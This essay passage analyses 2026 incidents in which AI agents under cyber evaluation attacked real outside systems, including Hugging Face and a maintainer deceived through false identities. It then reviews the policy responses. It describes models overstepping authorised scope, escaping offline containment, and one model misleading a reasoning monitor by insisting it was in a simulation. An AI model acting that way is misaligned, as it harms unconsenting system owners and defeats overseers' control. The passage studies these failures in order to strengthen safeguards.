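Critics can accept all of this and still worry that a reporting programme would encourage evaluators to give agents wider access. Once evaluators gain funding, publicity or higher scores from real flaws, an agent with wider access seems likely to find more of them. Some flaws exist only in cloud services that nobody can download, so an evaluator competing for credit has a reason to interpret the permitted scope of testing broadly. Exceptions also become easier to approve after each run that causes no visible trouble.

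The evaluator also bears only part of the cost of an accident. Suppose open internet access is worth $50,000 to an evaluator because it makes a test more realistic, but it carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the evaluator $1 million and outsiders $10 million. The evaluator's expected loss is $10,000, so opening the connection looks sensible to the evaluator. The expected loss to everyone is $110,000, more than twice the benefit. Credit for finding flaws on live systems would raise the evaluator's benefit above $50,000 without reducing the expected loss to outsiders.

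In 2026 the outsiders lost time as well as data. Hugging Face's staff had to investigate an attack without knowing who was behind it, and a maintainer had to argue with an agent using false identities. A penetration test also takes up staff time, but the system's owner has agreed to it.

There is some evidence that limits loosen in this way. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also describes open access and disabled filters as common practice in evaluations of advanced models.

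However, AISI loosened its limits to make its measurements realistic, and no published account of the 2026 incidents attributes them to a wish to find reportable flaws. AISI would have had the same reason to allow open access even if it had refused to report flaws. A reporting programme could strengthen the case for open access, but evaluators need firm limits on access whether or not they report anything.

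The incidents also brought little reward. OpenAI did present the Hugging Face attack as useful evidence that models can find new ways into real systems without seeing their source code. But the company also restricted its research systems, which slowed work, and withdrew the unreleased model from its researchers. An evaluator would hardly want to repeat the episode, but small violations are probably more tempting, such as a scan of a stranger's server that finds a real flaw and breaks nothing.

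### The Minnesota experiment

Academic security researchers faced a version of this problem in August 2020, when Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether the Linux kernel's maintainers would accept patches that quietly introduced vulnerabilities. They sent the patches under false identities and without the maintainers' permission. They said they stepped in before any of the flawed code could enter the kernel. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*, argued that open-source projects were vulnerable to this kind of sabotage.

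The university's ethics board had decided that the study wasn't research on human subjects, and a leading security conference accepted the paper. In April 2021, more poor-quality patches arrived from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected another experiment and stopped accepting the university's contributions. The researchers said the new patches came from a separate project that used an automatic tool. They apologised and withdrew the paper.

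The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then organised a review of 435 earlier contributions from the university. Reviewers found that the great majority were sound. If each took 15 minutes to check, the review would have taken about 109 hours of skilled work. It was necessary only because the maintainers could no longer trust the people who had sent the patches. The ban also affected people at the university who had nothing to do with the experiment.

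The case supports the worry about normalisation, because two institutions that could have objected let the study through. The ethics board apparently treated it as a test of a process, although the process consisted of people reading patches. A company running an AI evaluation may make the same mistake if its reviewers ask only whether the test involves human participants. AISI's agent also put malicious code in front of a maintainer, though nobody at the institute had planned to involve one.

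But the reaction to the study suggests that the norm against uninvited testing was strong, at least once the people affected found out. They could identify the university and refuse its patches. An outsider who sees an attack from an unknown AI agent can't respond this way until the evaluator comes forward, so putting the same pressure on AI evaluators depends on prompt disclosure.

Wu and Lu wanted to know how real reviewers behave, so they couldn't have tested on a copy of the kernel. They could have asked the project's leaders for permission without warning every reviewer, as companies do when they send staff fake phishing emails. The leaders could then have chosen a suitable time and kept the patches out of the code. Consent might have made the results a little less realistic, but the secrecy led the researchers to withdraw their paper and created a great deal of work for the maintainers.

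### What copies miss, and how to test it with consent

Evaluators don't need a live target to find most of the flaws worth sending to a patching pipeline. CyberGym, OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel and Irregular's FrontierCyber all found real flaws without one.

Live systems also have weaknesses that a clean copy of the software won't reveal. A company may have left an old server running, reused a password or connected two safe programs in an unsafe way. Anthropic's models used weaknesses of this kind. Fixing one usually protects only the system's owner and does little to improve shared software, so an evaluator has less reason to look for them without being asked.

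When a live test is worthwhile, an evaluator can ask the system's owner for permission. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which, with a university's agreement, the researchers had ten professional testers and several AI agents test its network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and did better than nine of the ten professionals. About 82% of its reports were valid, which implies roughly two false alarms. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

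The study also found limits that a simpler exercise might have missed. The agents raised more false alarms than people did and had trouble with programs that require a mouse and a screen. Most of the other agents did worse than most of the professionals. One university's network can't represent every kind of organisation, but the study is good evidence that evaluators can measure agents on a working network with its owner's knowledge.

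Evaluators can also consent to tests on their own live systems. AISI did this in July 2026, when its engineers used advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's research platform. An AI developer could offer similar testing to the maintainers it already sends reports to, many of whom run websites and build servers that they would probably like someone to check.

These alternatives make it possible to discourage uninvited tests without discouraging reports. If an agent finds a flaw on a system whose owner hadn't agreed to testing, the evaluator should tell the owner immediately. To avoid rewarding the uninvited test, the evaluator shouldn't count the flaw in a benchmark score, claim a bounty or advertise the finding as a success. Staff must also be able to report an accident without being punished, or they may say nothing.

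### What evaluators and governments have changed

#### Clearer scope

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the document's term for highly capable AI. The agencies ask organisations to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and restrictions, which would fill the gap in Anthropic's and AISI's prompts.

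Better instructions should prevent some incidents. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But clearer signs that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to the models' false beliefs about their environment. After these experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. It acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A truthful prompt can correct a false belief, but it may not restrain a model whose reasoning is biased toward continuing.

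Results for newer models are mixed. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The latter two acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In separate simulations that AISI described in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models had. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the next model will respect a boundary just because it is more capable.

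Australian government guidance of 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly and shutdown procedures that staff have tried. AISI now also checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route, which should make them less likely to try other routes.

#### Less internet access

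AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how it designs them. Staff now have to justify internet access for each cyber test instead of allowing it by default.

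OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluating the company's most advanced models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the decision to go offline to the series of incidents. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and the models still found new paths to the internet. This is another example of a consented live test, because OpenAI was testing its own containment. Every evaluator of strong agents could run the same kind of test before the real evaluation starts.

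Cutting off the internet can make a test understate the danger, because an agent that can't download a tool may fail a task that a real attacker with the same model would complete. As a compromise, the US guidance suggests letting agents reach only an approved list of addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. An evaluator can also keep local copies of common tools. Neither arrangement fully reproduces the open internet, but most of the tools an attacker needs are easy to predict.

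Monitoring can make switching off safeguards less risky, because a filter can raise an alarm without blocking the model. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. If either company had left such a filter running in the background, set to pause the test when it raised an alarm, it could have kept the measurement realistic and stopped the agent much sooner.

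Monitors that read a model's reasoning are less dependable than simpler checks on where its traffic is going. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation also misled the monitor. A check on the traffic's destination isn't affected by what the model claims.

#### Telling the people affected

The US guidance treats telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly as three separate practices. It also recommends that organisations set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. This would help a victim in Hugging Face's position if it could guess which company to contact.

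This guidance is voluntary. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some force, because most of the ten practices concern the organisation running the agent. The guidance also sets no penalty for an organisation that never detects an incident or decides not to disclose it.

Proposed legislation may not close the gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But it would require developers to report only certain severe events, and only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The breach happened during structured testing, so the bill's reporting duty apparently wouldn't have covered it. Exempting harm that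 stays inside a test makes sense, but the exemption should end when an evaluation enters someone else's system.

It is also unclear which organisation should give notice when several are involved. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside testers who run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In August, OpenAI promised to review how its testing partners agree on scope and notify people of incidents.

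As with reports of flaws, contracts could settle the matter before any new law does. They could require the evaluator to contact the affected owner within, say, 24 hours of confirming that an agent reached a real system, with the developer as a backup. The first message should list which systems the agent reached, when it reached them, what data it may have taken or changed, and which passwords to replace. It needn't explain the cause, since the owner can act on those facts while the investigation continues.
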